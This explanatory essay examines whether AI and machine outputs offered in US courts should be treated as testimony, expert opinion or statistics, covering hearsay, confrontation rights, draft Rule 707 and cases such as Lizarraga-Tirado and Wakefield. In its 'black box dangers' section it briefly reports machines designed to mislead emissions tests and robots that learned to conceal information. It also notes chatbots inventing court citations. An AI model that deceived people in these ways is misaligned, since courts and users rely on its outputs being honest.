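# AI outputs as evidence in court: testimony, expert opinion or statistics

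## The AI outputs that reach court and the rules that meet them

AI evidence is information that an artificial intelligence system has produced and a party offers in court to prove a fact. A prosecutor may offer a face search that links a suspect to a security camera image, and a company suing a rival may offer a program's estimate of its lost profits. Such an output can resemble a witness's testimony, an expert's opinion or a statistic about a group, and the law handles these differently. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses, judges screen an expert's methods before a jury hears the opinion, and courts have long hesitated to base a verdict on statistics alone. Much of the debate about AI evidence concerns which treatment an output should get. In *Artificial Justice*, a panel discussion by Grimm, Grossman and colleagues, the Basel law professor Sabine Gless gave the example of a driving assistance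 system that had rated a driver unfit to steer at the time of an accident. Gless asked whether that rating is a measurement, which human experts can explain, or a sort of "robot testimony".

The debate is most developed in the United States, where the Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts and most states have modeled their own rules on them.

### The basic rules of evidence

In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility (whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence) and the jury decides weight (how much to believe it). In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both. The party offering the evidence is called its proponent, and the party resisting it is called the opponent.

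Evidence must first be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case at least a little more or less probable. Most AI tools estimate probabilities, so their output tends to meet this low standard, as Baker and Hobart (2025) point out in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for US judges. The judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, or of unfair prejudice, substantially outweighs its value. Baker and Hobart see that danger with AI because jurors may assume an output has the authority of science.

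Hearsay, a better-known ground for exclusion, is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Suppose a neighbour told a police officer that Smith ran out of the house. The officer generally may not repeat this to the jury as proof that Smith ran, because the opponent has no chance to question the neighbour about the distance, the light or an old grudge. The rule has many exceptions, including one for routine business records. In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives the accused the right to face and question the witnesses against them, known as the confrontation right. For AI, the important part of the federal definition of hearsay is that it covers only statements made by a person.

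Authentication is easier to establish than reliability. The proponent must show that an item is what the proponent claims, for instance that a recording came from the shop's camera or a printout from a particular machine. The judge needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to agree. An authentic printout can still be wrong. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes the standard for authentication as significantly lower than the one for reliability (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

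Lay (ordinary) witnesses mostly testify to what they saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give opinions that draw on special training or experience. The expert may base an opinion on material that the jury could not hear directly, if others in the field would reasonably rely on it. But the expert must pass the reliability test, in which the judge checks the data and methods behind the opinion.

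The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be before the party with the burden of proof wins. In most civil cases the claim must be more likely true than not, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far more demanding standard that judges generally refuse to express as a number. Since a 1987 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have also used the civil standard for their own findings on admissibility, including in criminal trials. A judge may therefore admit a face match after finding that the method is more likely sound than not, and the jury may still find that the match falls far short of proving guilt.

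### What a trained model does

AI has no settled definition. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at Waterloo who sat on the same panel as Gless, described it as "whatever a computer can't do until it can", after which people call it software. The committee's latest draft rule defines it more formally as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans have set.

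Many of the disputed systems use machine learning. Their developers supply examples and a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs fit those examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. Baker and Hobart illustrate this with photographs that people have labelled "lion" or "tiger". The procedure adjusts the weights over many rounds to reduce the model's errors, until the model can sort photographs that were not in the training set, even though nobody wrote a rule about stripes. The model may also have learned an unwanted pattern. Baker and Hobart warn that a face recognition system can match two photographs because their backgrounds or lighting are similar, and that this may be difficult or impossible to discover in a network with many layers.

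Developers measure accuracy on examples held back from training. If some of those examples have leaked into the training set, the model will look more accurate than it is. The measurement also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so a system that did well on sharp, front-facing portraits may do badly on a blurred image from a ceiling camera.

An AI system's output can be a label ("tiger"), a score or a piece of text. A confidence score is a number showing how strongly the system's calculation favours an answer. Text comes from language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models learn statistical patterns in how words follow one another from vast amounts of writing, and they compose an answer by predicting it piece by piece. This method is best at producing fluent prose, but it can also produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, which have included citations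 of court cases that never existed.

### Five outputs

The simplest output in the debate is the *map pin*, or tack, which a program places on a map at the coordinates it is given. In 2003 Border Patrol agents arrested a man near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegal re-entry. He said he had still been on the Mexican side and the agents must have crossed the border in the dark. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. At trial the government showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a tack labelled with those coordinates, clearly north of the border. Nobody at the trial explained who or what had placed the tack, so the appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical one. Kozinski (2015), writing for the court in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, held that the tack was not hearsay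 because the program, not a person, had placed it. Malfunction and tampering were matters for authentication, an objection the defence had not raised.

Google Earth places a tack by fixed rules, without training, and few people would call that AI today. But it fits Grossman's remark fairly well, since Kozinski begins his opinion by recalling that the same job used to take a sextant, a compass and quite a bit of skill.

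The *DNA calculation* deals with samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from the grip of a gun. An analyst can compare a clean sample from one person with a suspect's profile fairly directly. In a mixture, the signals overlap, some are missing, and it is often unclear which belong to whom. Mixture software, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, takes in the laboratory's readings, usually with an assumption about how many people contributed. The program tries a very large number of combinations of profiles and scores how well each would account for the readings. It then uses the suspect's profile and figures on how common each genetic variant is in the population to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of one million describes the strength of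 the finding and does not mean that the odds of guilt are a million to one. Here too the core of the program is a statistical model that people designed, and training plays a smaller part than in face recognition.

To find a *face match*, the police search a photograph, perhaps a still from a shop's camera, against a database of known faces. The system reduces each face to a set of numbers and returns a ranked list of the people whose numbers are closest to those of the face in the photograph. The match is one candidate from that list. Baker and Hobart report that the FBI's system had access to 641 million photographs and that, by the bureau's own account, it was 86% accurate at finding the right person when it could return fifty candidates. Those figures date from 2019 and the technology has improved a great deal since, but the output is still a list. If fifty different people are on it,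 at least forty-nine are the wrong person, and all fifty are wrong if the culprit's photograph was never in the database. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also brings more innocent people to the investigators' attention.

The *risk score* predicts whether someone will reoffend. The system takes facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal record and sometimes employment or housing, and returns a number or a band like "high risk", based on what happened to earlier people with similar facts. The most disputed example is COMPAS, a commercial product. Mireille Hildebrandt, another member of the panel, recounted how the company had answered charges of racial bias by stating that its error rate was the same across populations. The journalist Julia Angwin then showed that Black people more often received a wrongly high prediction and white people a wrongly low one.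 The company replied that this was simply how statistics works. Hildebrandt rejects that answer, because developers can instruct an algorithm to equalise the wrongly high predictions, though this produces more errors of some other kind. Risk scores mostly reach judges deciding on bail, parole or sentence, and most of the federal evidence rules do not apply at bail and sentencing hearings. Baker and Hobart add that not all of these tools use machine learning.

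The newest of the five is the *chatbot answer*. Someone types in a description of a crime, or uploads the case file, and a language model returns a paragraph concluding that the defendant did it. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who imagines a victim or a police officer telling the court that ChatGPT had identified the perpetrator. So far this seems mostly hypothetical. In written testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert.

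### Three ways in

How closely a judge examines an AI output depends a good deal on who presents it. Scrutiny is strictest when the output comes in through an expert who relied on the system. For example, a DNA analyst runs the mixture software, studies the result and gives an opinion based partly on it. The judge then applies the reliability test to the analyst's reliance on the software, and the opponent can question the analyst about the program's settings, assumptions and record of errors.

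An ordinary witness may instead report what the machine produced. Furman gives the example of a face recognition operator who "pressed the button" and could not explain how the software reached its result. This witness offers no opinion of their own, so it is unclear whether the reliability test applies, and the hearsay rule is little help when a program produced the name on the screen. The map pin trial had the same difficulty on a small scale. Defence counsel could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates accurately, but had no reason to ask her about the tack, because she had not made it. The chatbot answer would probably reach court this way too. Bellin regards non-expert testimony about AI outputs as a gap in the rules.

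The third way to bring AI output into evidence requires no witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate results, and the certificate authenticates the output. This spares the parties the expense of calling a technician to confirm something routine, and the opponent gets advance notice. The certificate covers only authenticity. Under the official note to the rule, the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable, but has no witness to question about it.

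A proponent with a weak system may therefore do better without an expert, which is a little perverse. Furman's committee responded with draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test to AI output offered without an expert. In May 2026 the committee set aside a revised version for further study, and according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the project.

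### Fabricated recordings

With all five outputs, the proponent acknowledges that a machine produced the conclusion, and the parties argue over whether the machine was right. A deepfake, by contrast, is an image, video or audio recording that someone has fabricated or altered with generative AI, and its proponent presents it as genuine. The parties then argue over whether the recorded event happened. That is a question of authenticity, and it hardly matters whether the law would class the item as testimony, expert opinion or statistics.

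The federal committee has treated the two problems separately. Its working draft on deepfakes would require the opponent to produce some evidence of fabrication, after which the proponent would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding that draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges had dealt with the issue. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is addressing both problems at once, with draft rules on AI-generated evidence and on deepfakes, as Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

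Both problems can arise in one trial. If a party offers a detection program's finding that a video is fake, the video's authenticity is in dispute, and the finding is itself an acknowledged AI output that may be wrong.

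## Testimony: whether a machine can be a witness

All five outputs convey a claim about the world, and lawyers readily describe them as testimony. But the word has different meanings in philosophy, the hearsay rule and the confrontation right, and an output can be testimony in one sense but not the others. Some judges have decided the hearsay question and assumed that this also settled the confrontation question.

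### What testimony means

Philosophers count as testimony any report that someone believes on another person's word, in court or out of it. Most of what people know reaches them this way, including their own date of birth, and philosophers disagree about what justifies believing it. David Hume thought experience justifies it, because reports have usually matched the facts, so a report is evidence in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought a listener may believe a speaker without checking past reports, unless there is some reason for doubt. Richard Moran, a philosopher at Harvard, emphasizes that the speaker vouches for what they say. If a stranger tells a traveller the wrong time and the traveller misses a train as a result, the traveller can fairly blame the stranger.

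A traveller who reads the time from a station clock is in much the same position as one who asks a stranger, since neither has checked the source. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who considers knowledge from instruments "closely related" to knowledge from testimony. There is little difference between the two on Hume's account, but on Moran's they differ in kind, because nobody gives their word when a clock shows the time. A chatbot makes the comparison harder because its answer has the form of a person's word, though nobody has given it.

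Hearsay law has a narrower definition. Under federal Rule 801, a statement is something a person says, writes or does intending to assert something. A shiver conveys information, as a nod in answer to a question does, but only the nod is a statement. Roth suspects that when the drafters of modern evidence codes limited the rule to persons, they were thinking more of dogs than of machines. If a bloodhound had counted as the speaker, evidence of the trail it followed would have been hearsay.

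Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court has interpreted the "witnesses" whom an accused has a right to confront as people who make testimonial statements, roughly those made to establish facts for a prosecution. If the maker of such a statement does not testify, the prosecution may generally use it only when the maker is unavailable and the accused has already had a chance to question them. A signed accusation in a police file is ordinarily both hearsay and testimonial, but a remark to a friend over dinner may be hearsay without being testimonial.

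### Roth's argument

Roth begins by distinguishing a thing from a source. If the prosecution shows the jury a bloodstained knife from the defendant's purse, someone has to prove that it is the same knife, but after that the jurors can look at it and reason for themselves. If a neighbour reports seeing the knife go into the purse, the jurors may reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the value of the report depends on the neighbour's credibility.

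Roth's next premise is that some machines are sources too. When a breath-testing machine prints 0.09, the prosecution offers the printout to persuade the jury that the figure is true. Jurors cannot see the alcohol on the printout the way they can see blood on a knife. Roth calls such outputs "conveyances" and avoids the word "assertion", which in hearsay law implies an intention.

Roth argues that machines can mislead in ways that parallel the hearsay dangers, the four reasons lawyers give for distrusting second-hand reports. The absent speaker may have lied (insincerity), spoken unclearly (ambiguity), forgotten (memory loss) or seen badly (misperception). The black box dangers she identifies in machines are falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error.

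Falsehood by design in a machine corresponds to insincerity in a human witness. Volkswagen engineers, for example, deliberately programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Roth cites an experiment in which robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that revealed the food's location to other robots.

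A machine's output can be ambiguous, much as a human witness can be inarticulate. Roth imagines an eyewitness who claims to be "damn sure" about a suspect and means about 80% sure, while the jury takes it to mean 99%. Questioning the witness would reveal the difference. A diagnostic program that reports the "most likely" cause of death is open to the same kind of misunderstanding, and so is a digital thermometer whose dying battery makes an eight look like a six.

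Analytical errors, by far the largest group, correspond to misperception. Some are programming mistakes, such as one in a DNA program that altered the match statistics in several Queensland cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. Others come from bad assumptions or inputs, as when an officer tests a driver's breath too soon after the driver has vomited and the machine measures alcohol left in the mouth. Faulty learning can also cause errors. For example, a system trained on three hundred street encounters labelled by police might classify people who shake hands three times as drug dealers.

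Roth's list has no counterpart to memory loss. The closest is probably a police database that still shows a warrant the courts resolved long ago, which she treats as a false input. Her argument does not need an exact parallel. If the law tests human witnesses because of these dangers, and some machine outputs carry similar dangers, then jurors need ways to test those machines too. The argument does not depend on whether a machine thinks. Roth regards machine credibility as a legal construct that is justified if it makes verdicts more accurate.

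One can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that "testimony" is the right category for machine outputs. A smudged or misread fingerprint can mislead too, and courts deal with this by having an expert explain it. The parallel with the hearsay dangers shows that machine outputs need scrutiny, but not which kind. Roth wants judges to apply the reliability test to machines, but she objects that the test only determines whether evidence is admitted. Once a judge has let a human expert testify, the opponent can still attack the expert's credibility in front of the jury, and she thinks an opponent should be able to do the same to a machine.

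### Which outputs depend on credibility

A machine's complexity does not determine whether its output raises these problems. Roth sets aside conduits, which carry a person's words. If a witness's email accuses John of running a red light, the accusation is the witness's. She also sets aside tools, such as a microscope or a laser that makes fingerprints visible, because a person observes and reports the result. Finally, she sets aside output that a party offers for some purpose other than its truth, such as a printout offered only to prove that the printer had ink. The rest is credibility-dependent evidence, which ranges from photographs and pendulum clocks to breath-testing machines and expert systems.

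The map pin belongs in that category because the government offered it to prove where the coordinates were. It is a mild case, since anyone can check Google Earth against a known landmark.

In the DNA calculation, the device that copies a small amount of DNA millions of times, so that there is enough to test, is a tool, but the mixture software is a source. Roth's best example shows why the software's credibility matters. After a twelve-year-old boy was strangled in Potsdam, New York, in 2011, suspicion fell on Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. Analysts could not tell whether Hillary had contributed to a DNA mixture under the boy's fingernail. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the same data analysed with STRmix, which gave a figure of 300,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed. Two human experts who disagreed this sharply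 would have had to explain themselves to a jury. The trial judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that produced the data had not done its own validation studies of the software, and Hillary was acquitted.

A face match can fall into more than one category, depending on how the police use it. If they treat the software's list of possible matches as a lead, and a trained examiner then compares the photographs and gives an opinion, the software is mostly a tool. If a detective testifies that the system picked out the defendant, the jury is relying on the software. These uses are not entirely separate, because an examiner who knows that the system ranked someone first may look at the photographs differently.

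The risk score is credibility-dependent, and Roth lists dangerousness scores among the software that developers build with legal proceedings in mind. Errors in a score are also harder to detect than a misplaced tack on a map, because when a judge considers a defendant's risk of reoffending, there is not yet any event to compare the score with.

How the law treats a chatbot's answer depends on what a party offers it to prove. Hope Newkirk's *Can Algorithms Be Declarants?* (2025) discusses a chatbot that tells a user the filing deadline for an injury claim. If a party offers that answer to prove what the deadline was, its value as evidence depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If the user offers it only to explain why they filed late, it does not matter whether the chatbot was right. A chatbot's summary of a police file may also repeat what human witnesses told an officer. Those statements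 are ordinary hearsay, however the law treats the summary itself.

### The tack in court

Kozinski's opinion in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the map pin case, is the clearest judicial statement that a machine's claim is not hearsay. The two arresting agents testified that they knew the area and were certain they had been north of the border, and a satellite image with a tack on it supported their testimony. The defence objected that the image and the tack were both hearsay, the image because it asserted what the desert looked like and the tack because it asserted where the arrest took place.

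Kozinski quickly concluded that the image was not hearsay because, like a photograph, it shows a scene as it was at one moment and contains no assertion. He found the tack more difficult because labels on a map do contain assertions. A dot with a town's name, for example, is an assertion that there is a town at that spot. If a person had placed the tack by hand and typed in the label, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X marking hidden treasure on a paper map. The objection therefore depended on who had placed the tack.

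The judges could rely on their own test in Google Earth because of judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact without proof if it can be established from a source that nobody could reasonably question. A person had typed in the numbers, but the program worked out where the tack should go, so the program made the relevant assertion and the hearsay rule did not apply. Kozinski noted that five other federal appeal courts had reached the same conclusion about machines. If the defence had objected to authentication instead, the government would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable, perhaps through a programmer or someone who regularly worked with it. Kozinski added that the confrontation right did not apply either, because the tack was not hearsay.

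The result seems right, since the agent was there to be questioned and hardly anybody doubts that Google Earth can place a point on a map. The reasoning is harder to accept. Kozinski accepts Roth's main premise, that the program asserted something, but finds that the hearsay rule doesn't apply to it. The judges' experiment showed that the program had placed the tack, but not that the location was correct, since a program with an error in its map would repeat the error each time. The argument also doesn't depend on the program being simple, so if it holds for a tack, it holds for a chatbot's conclusion that the defendant is guilty.

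### The programmer as the real speaker

If every statement must come from a person, a machine's output might count as a statement its programmers made in advance, since the machine follows their instructions. Some courts have taken this view. Roth cites a 2008 Delaware decision that excluded MapQuest's estimates of driving time as hearsay, and by the mid-1990s most federal courts were analyzing all computer records under the hearsay exceptions. The theory helps defendants, because the prosecution would have to bring the programmer to court or lose the evidence.

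Roth rejects the view that a machine's output is its programmer's testimony, because designing a machine that observes events is different from observing them. The people who wrote the software for a breath-testing machine never met the driver. With machine learning, developers are even further removed from the output, since they often cannot predict what their systems will produce.

Roth attributes a machine's conclusion to what Itiel Dror and Jennifer Mnookin, writing about fingerprint technology, called distributed cognition, rather than to the programmer. In distributed cognition, people and devices reach a conclusion together, and none of them is its only source. Human experts also work this way. A psychologist who diagnoses schizophrenia draws on teachers, textbooks and interviews with the patient's family, yet courts treat the diagnosis as the psychologist's own and do not summon the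 teachers. Roth compares the programmer to the teachers. Jurors may sometimes need to hear from the programmer to assess the machine, but the machine is still a source in its own right.

Roth acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A psychologist can decide that a teacher was wrong, but a machine cannot judge for itself how far to trust its programmer. Laguardia (2020) reports in *Highlighting the Failure of Criminal Courts to Adequately Test Machine Evidence* that the law professor Brian Sites therefore prefers a middle position. Because operators choose the settings for a test, Sites would treat the result as a joint statement by operator and machine and require the operator to testify.

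The view that fits best seems to depend on the output. The DNA calculation rests on the analyst's assumption about the number of contributors and on the developers' decisions about how to allow for contamination and missing signals. These are contestable judgements by identifiable people, so it is fair to call the result a joint statement. Almost no human judgement about the arrest went into the tack. A chatbot's developers are remote from the crime, and the most important human contribution may be the question. An officer's question, such as "Did Smith do it?", shapes the chatbot's answer much as a leading question shapes a witness's.

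### Making AI output hearsay

In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Jeffrey Bellin suggests closing the gap for ordinary witnesses by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence. This would not require a human speaker behind the machine's statement. The hearsay rule already stops an officer from telling the jury that a bystander named the defendant. Bellin, who calls other people "the most complex machines of all", would also stop the officer from saying that ChatGPT named the defendant.

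Not all AI statements would become inadmissible. Bellin thinks the hearsay framework is "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting them. The exception for business records might, for example, admit a bank's routine automated logs, and the residual exception, which lets a judge admit hearsay with strong guarantees of trustworthiness, could admit the output of a well-tested system. Experts could still rely on AI tools, as they can on other inadmissible material, subject to the reliability test. Other exceptions make little sense for a machine, such as the one for excited utterances, which assumes that a startled person has had no time to invent a story.

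Roth had considered a broad exclusion rule of this kind in 2017 and decided against it. The hearsay rule is built around the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, and she thought it could not easily be adapted to sources incapable of any of them. Courts had turned to machines partly to escape the weaknesses of human witnesses, so excluding machines altogether might make verdicts worse. The hearsay rule was also already unpopular for excluding much useful evidence, with exceptions that rest more on tradition than on research. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth extends the complaint to evidence law as a whole, which she thinks relies too much on cross-examination even for some witnesses who can be cross-examined, such as eyewitnesses.

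The federal rules committee also doubts that hearsay is the right category for AI outputs. Furman's report explains that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee considers the problem closer to that of an unreliable expert, so it drafted Rule 707.

That reason is not enough by itself, because nobody can cross-examine a dead bystander either, and the law generally treats this as grounds for excluding the bystander's words. The better argument is that the hearsay rule is meant to give the proponent a reason to bring a living bystander to court. A chatbot can't be brought to court in that sense, but the proponent could bring an expert on it. A hearsay rule would encourage this by excluding the output when offered through a lay witness while still allowing expert testimony. For the officer with ChatGPT, Bellin's rule and the committee's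 draft would therefore often produce the same result. They differ more over routine output, where Bellin can use exceptions that courts have applied for decades, while the committee would have to say which systems count as AI.

Bellin's change might also affect criminal trials. Courts have kept machines outside the confrontation right largely because their output is not hearsay. If it became hearsay, judges would have to find another reason to keep machines outside the right, or reconsider.

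### Machines as accusers

That line of cases begins with *United States v. Washington*, which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2007. As Laguardia recounts it, police stopped a man for erratic driving and took his blood, which a laboratory tested. At trial the laboratory's director presented the results, and none of the technicians who had run the tests appeared. The man argued that the results were the technicians' statements and that he had a right to question them. The court replied that the machine had made the statements, because the technicians knew only what it had printed and could not have confirmed or denied on their own that his blood contained drugs or alcohol.

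Another federal court agreed the next year in *United States v. Moon*, writing that instrument readouts are not statements, "so it does not matter whether they are 'testimonial.'" Courts have since applied the same reasoning to breath tests, DNA results and traffic camera time stamps.

This reasoning oddly weakens the claim to question the technicians as the machine improves, because the technicians have less to observe. Yet the technicians in *Washington* knew things that the machine could not record, such as whether the blood came from the right man. According to Laguardia, Sites finds it troubling that courts accept such results when nobody with first-hand knowledge testifies that the laboratory tested the right sample.

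The Supreme Court took that worry seriously in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), another drink-driving case. The analyst who had signed the blood report was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution sent a colleague who had neither watched nor reviewed the test. New Mexico's highest court had allowed this because it considered the analyst a "mere scrivener" who copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, because the report also contained the analyst's own certified statements that the sample had arrived sealed and that he had followed the procedure.

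Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed but wrote separately to list questions the Court was leaving open, including whether a state could introduce "raw data generated by a machine" together with an expert's testimony. Ronald Coleman notes in *Human Confrontation* (2026) that the Court has still not decided how the confrontation right applies to automated statements. He adds that even in Sotomayor's example, a human expert would testify in court.

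New York's highest court considered a more sophisticated machine in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The prosecution in a murder case had relied on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA mixtures, and the defendant argued that he had a right to confront the program's source code. An intermediate court had treated the report as testimonial. Borrowing Roth's idea, it accepted that humans and software had produced the report together, and it did not rule out that an AI system might one day count as a declarant, the law's term for the maker of a statement. But it regarded Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele and testified at the trial, as the declarant in this case. The highest court also refused to treat the code as a witness, and the defence had been able to cross-examine Perlin. Few defendants will have the chance to question a program's inventor, so *Wakefield* is a poor test of what happens when the only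 available witness is the person who ran the program.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested a set of suspected drugs had left the laboratory, and another analyst gave an opinion based on the first one's notes and report. Arizona's courts had allowed this on the theory that the notes merely showed the basis for the second analyst's opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that theory because the notes supported the opinion only if what they recorded was true, so the state was asking the jury to believe the absent analyst. The Court left it to Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

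Lower courts now disagree about how much *Smith* prohibits. On a narrow reading, it stops an expert from disclosing an absent colleague's testimonial statements to the jury, which the rules in federal courts already restrict. On a broad reading, it also stops the expert from relying on them. Furman reports that the broad reading appears to be the majority view, and that the committee has put off any change to the rule on what experts may rely on because the Supreme Court will probably have to resolve the question.

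The split could matter a good deal for machines. If the broad reading prevails and raw machine data remains nobody's statement, an expert who relied on an absent colleague's interpretation of a DNA mixture would breach the confrontation right, but an expert who relied on a program's interpretation would not. A laboratory could avoid the problem by replacing the colleague with the program. This would only partly work for now, because people still collect and label samples and choose the program's settings, and their notes about this remain human statements.

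Coleman argues that the Constitution should not permit such an escape. If a program takes over a job whose results were testimonial when a person did it, he would generally treat the program's results as testimonial too. He and Roth both compare machine accusations with the abuse that the Sixth Amendment was meant to end. In 1603 the judges at Sir Walter Raleigh's treason trial had the accusations of his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, read to the jury, and refused Raleigh's demand that Cobham appear. Roth adds that the officials who took such statements in private shaped them by choosing the questions, as developers and prosecutors now shape output by choosing assumptions and software. Justice Goodwin Liu of the California Supreme Court likewise warned in a 2012 dissent against recreating the old practice "through machines instead of magistrates".

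The first textual objection is that the Amendment gives defendants a right to confront "witnesses", which suggests people. The second is that the rules of evidence define a statement as a person's. Coleman answers the second well by noting that a constitutional right does not depend on the wording of a procedural rule. He answers the first by arguing that the Court has tied "witness" to testimonial statements, which it defines mainly by their purpose and formality, and that an automated forensic report can meet that definition. This is plausible for the DNA calculation, which a laboratory runs to produce evidence against a suspect. It is less plausible for a gunshot detector, whose purpose may be to send officers to an emergency. The argument would also do little to help a defendant challenge the risk score, because the confrontation right generally does not extend to sentencing.

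### What a machine lacks

A human witness swears an oath, means what they say and can go to prison for lying. None of this is true of a machine, and whether that matters depends on the purpose of each of these features.

The oath is meant to deter lying by appealing to the witness's conscience and fear of punishment. It doesn't prevent mistakes caused by poor eyesight, and it wouldn't stop a breath-testing machine from mistaking acetone for alcohol. Most of the black box dangers are forms of error, so the missing oath is a small loss. If someone has designed a system to mislead, it would help to put that person, not the machine, under oath.

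Intention has a similar role in the hearsay rule. Somebody who opens an umbrella shows that they believe it is raining, but courts generally do not treat this as a statement, because people seldom open umbrellas to deceive. By the same reasoning, a machine's lack of intention is a reason not to apply the rule to its output, but it removes only the risk of insincerity. The output may still be ambiguous or based on misperception.

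Lower courts have given this point more weight in confrontation cases, reasoning that a machine does not know it is helping to convict anyone. Roth thinks the machine's ignorance is irrelevant when the state knows that it is. The Supreme Court's test helps her argument because it judges a statement's purpose objectively. *Ohio v. Clark* (2015) is less helpful to her. There the Court said that statements by very young children would rarely be testimonial, partly because such children do not understand the criminal justice system. Coleman asks whether that reason would have to change if machines, which understand the system no better, could make testimonial statements.

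Liability to punishment is the most important of the three. Other deterrents can take its place, since a company whose product gives false results can lose its customers. But the threat of punishment also reflects the idea that an accuser answers for the accusation, which is close to Moran's view of what it is to tell somebody something. Roth quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that to assert a proposition is to make oneself responsible for its truth. She suggests that accusing someone may be easier when one builds an algorithm to do it, and that something is lost if the people responsible never have to vouch for the result.

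Even a flawless DNA program would leave the defendant with no accuser to face. Coleman concludes that a live human witness is necessary however accurate the machine is. Roth, who gives more weight to accuracy, would accept other ways of testing the machine if they worked. This disagreement hardly arises in a civil case. A company that offers a program's estimate of its lost profits has made the claim itself, is present to defend it, and does not get the money if the court does not believe it.

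## Cross-examination: what can replace it when the source is a machine

Whether other tests can replace cross-examination depends on what it does for a human witness, and it does several separate jobs.

If the neighbour who told a police officer that Smith ran out of the house testifies, defence counsel can ask whether she and Smith had quarrelled, which might reveal a reason to lie. Counsel can also ask about the street lighting to test what she could see, and about when she first mentioned the incident to test her memory. Counsel may get her to admit that she saw a man of Smith's build but not his face. The jurors watch her answer, and she has to accuse Smith in his presence.

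When the source is a machine, there is no witness for the jurors to watch or the defendant to face. Counsel can still do most of the other work of cross-examination by other means. They can hire somebody to read the code for signs of deliberate deception, and test the machine's perception with samples whose answers are known. Logs are usually more reliable than memory, and Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, considers a breath-testing machine's records of calibration, maintenance and past results more useful than questioning the person who ran the test. Counsel might ask an eyewitness whether she could have recognised someone with the street light off. With a machine, an expert can change an input and see whether the output changes.

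These substitutes may work better than cross-examination. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), Roth argues that cross-examination suits one-off lies, whereas software tends to repeat the same errors across cases. A testifying programmer can explain the program only in broad strokes. Mistaken eyewitnesses pose a similar problem, since they are sincere and their mistakes follow recurring patterns. US law therefore already checks some identifications before the jury hears them, with a hearing on whether the police arranged a suggestive procedure.

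Courts have often only observed that a machine cannot take the stand. Welton's main example is Angelo Weeden's 2019 trial for assault in Pennsylvania. Prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, to show that he had fired twice at a particular place and time. The appeal court said nobody could cross-examine the report's maker because a computer system had generated it. It also held that the report's main purpose was not prosecution, which would have defeated his claim anyway. Welton replies that the trial court could have ordered disclosure of the system's error rates. One Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and company employees had routinely modified results at police request.

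### Matching the test to the machine

Welton takes for granted that a defendant should have some right to confront a machine and asks what would make that right useful. For Welton, the answer depends on the machine's inputs, whether it learned from examples, how complicated its code is, how much its operator decides, and how much it wears out or changes over time. A breath-testing machine and a face recognition system differ on nearly all of these, so a remedy that works for one may be a waste of money for the other.

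Questioning the operator is worthwhile when the operator has made real choices. Someone using a radar gun has to point it but decides almost nothing else. An officer who runs a face search may first have altered the lighting in the photograph or set the threshold above which the system reports a confident match. Jurors will probably remember an officer struggling to defend a bad threshold better than a document that records it. Welton doubts that questioning the analyst in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), one of the Supreme Court's main confrontation cases, would have achieved much, because the analyst had done little more than certify a drug test.

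Courts usually refuse to call programmers as witnesses, reasoning that nobody can tell which of them is responsible. Welton answers that software companies store their code in repositories that record who wrote each line, and that finding the right person is ordinary work for an engineer. Programmers' testimony is most useful when the code is very long. TrueAllele, the DNA program, has about 170,000 lines, and one defendant faced a $15,000 bill to have them reviewed. Questioning someone who knows the program for an hour could cost less, and the company would reveal less of its trade secret.

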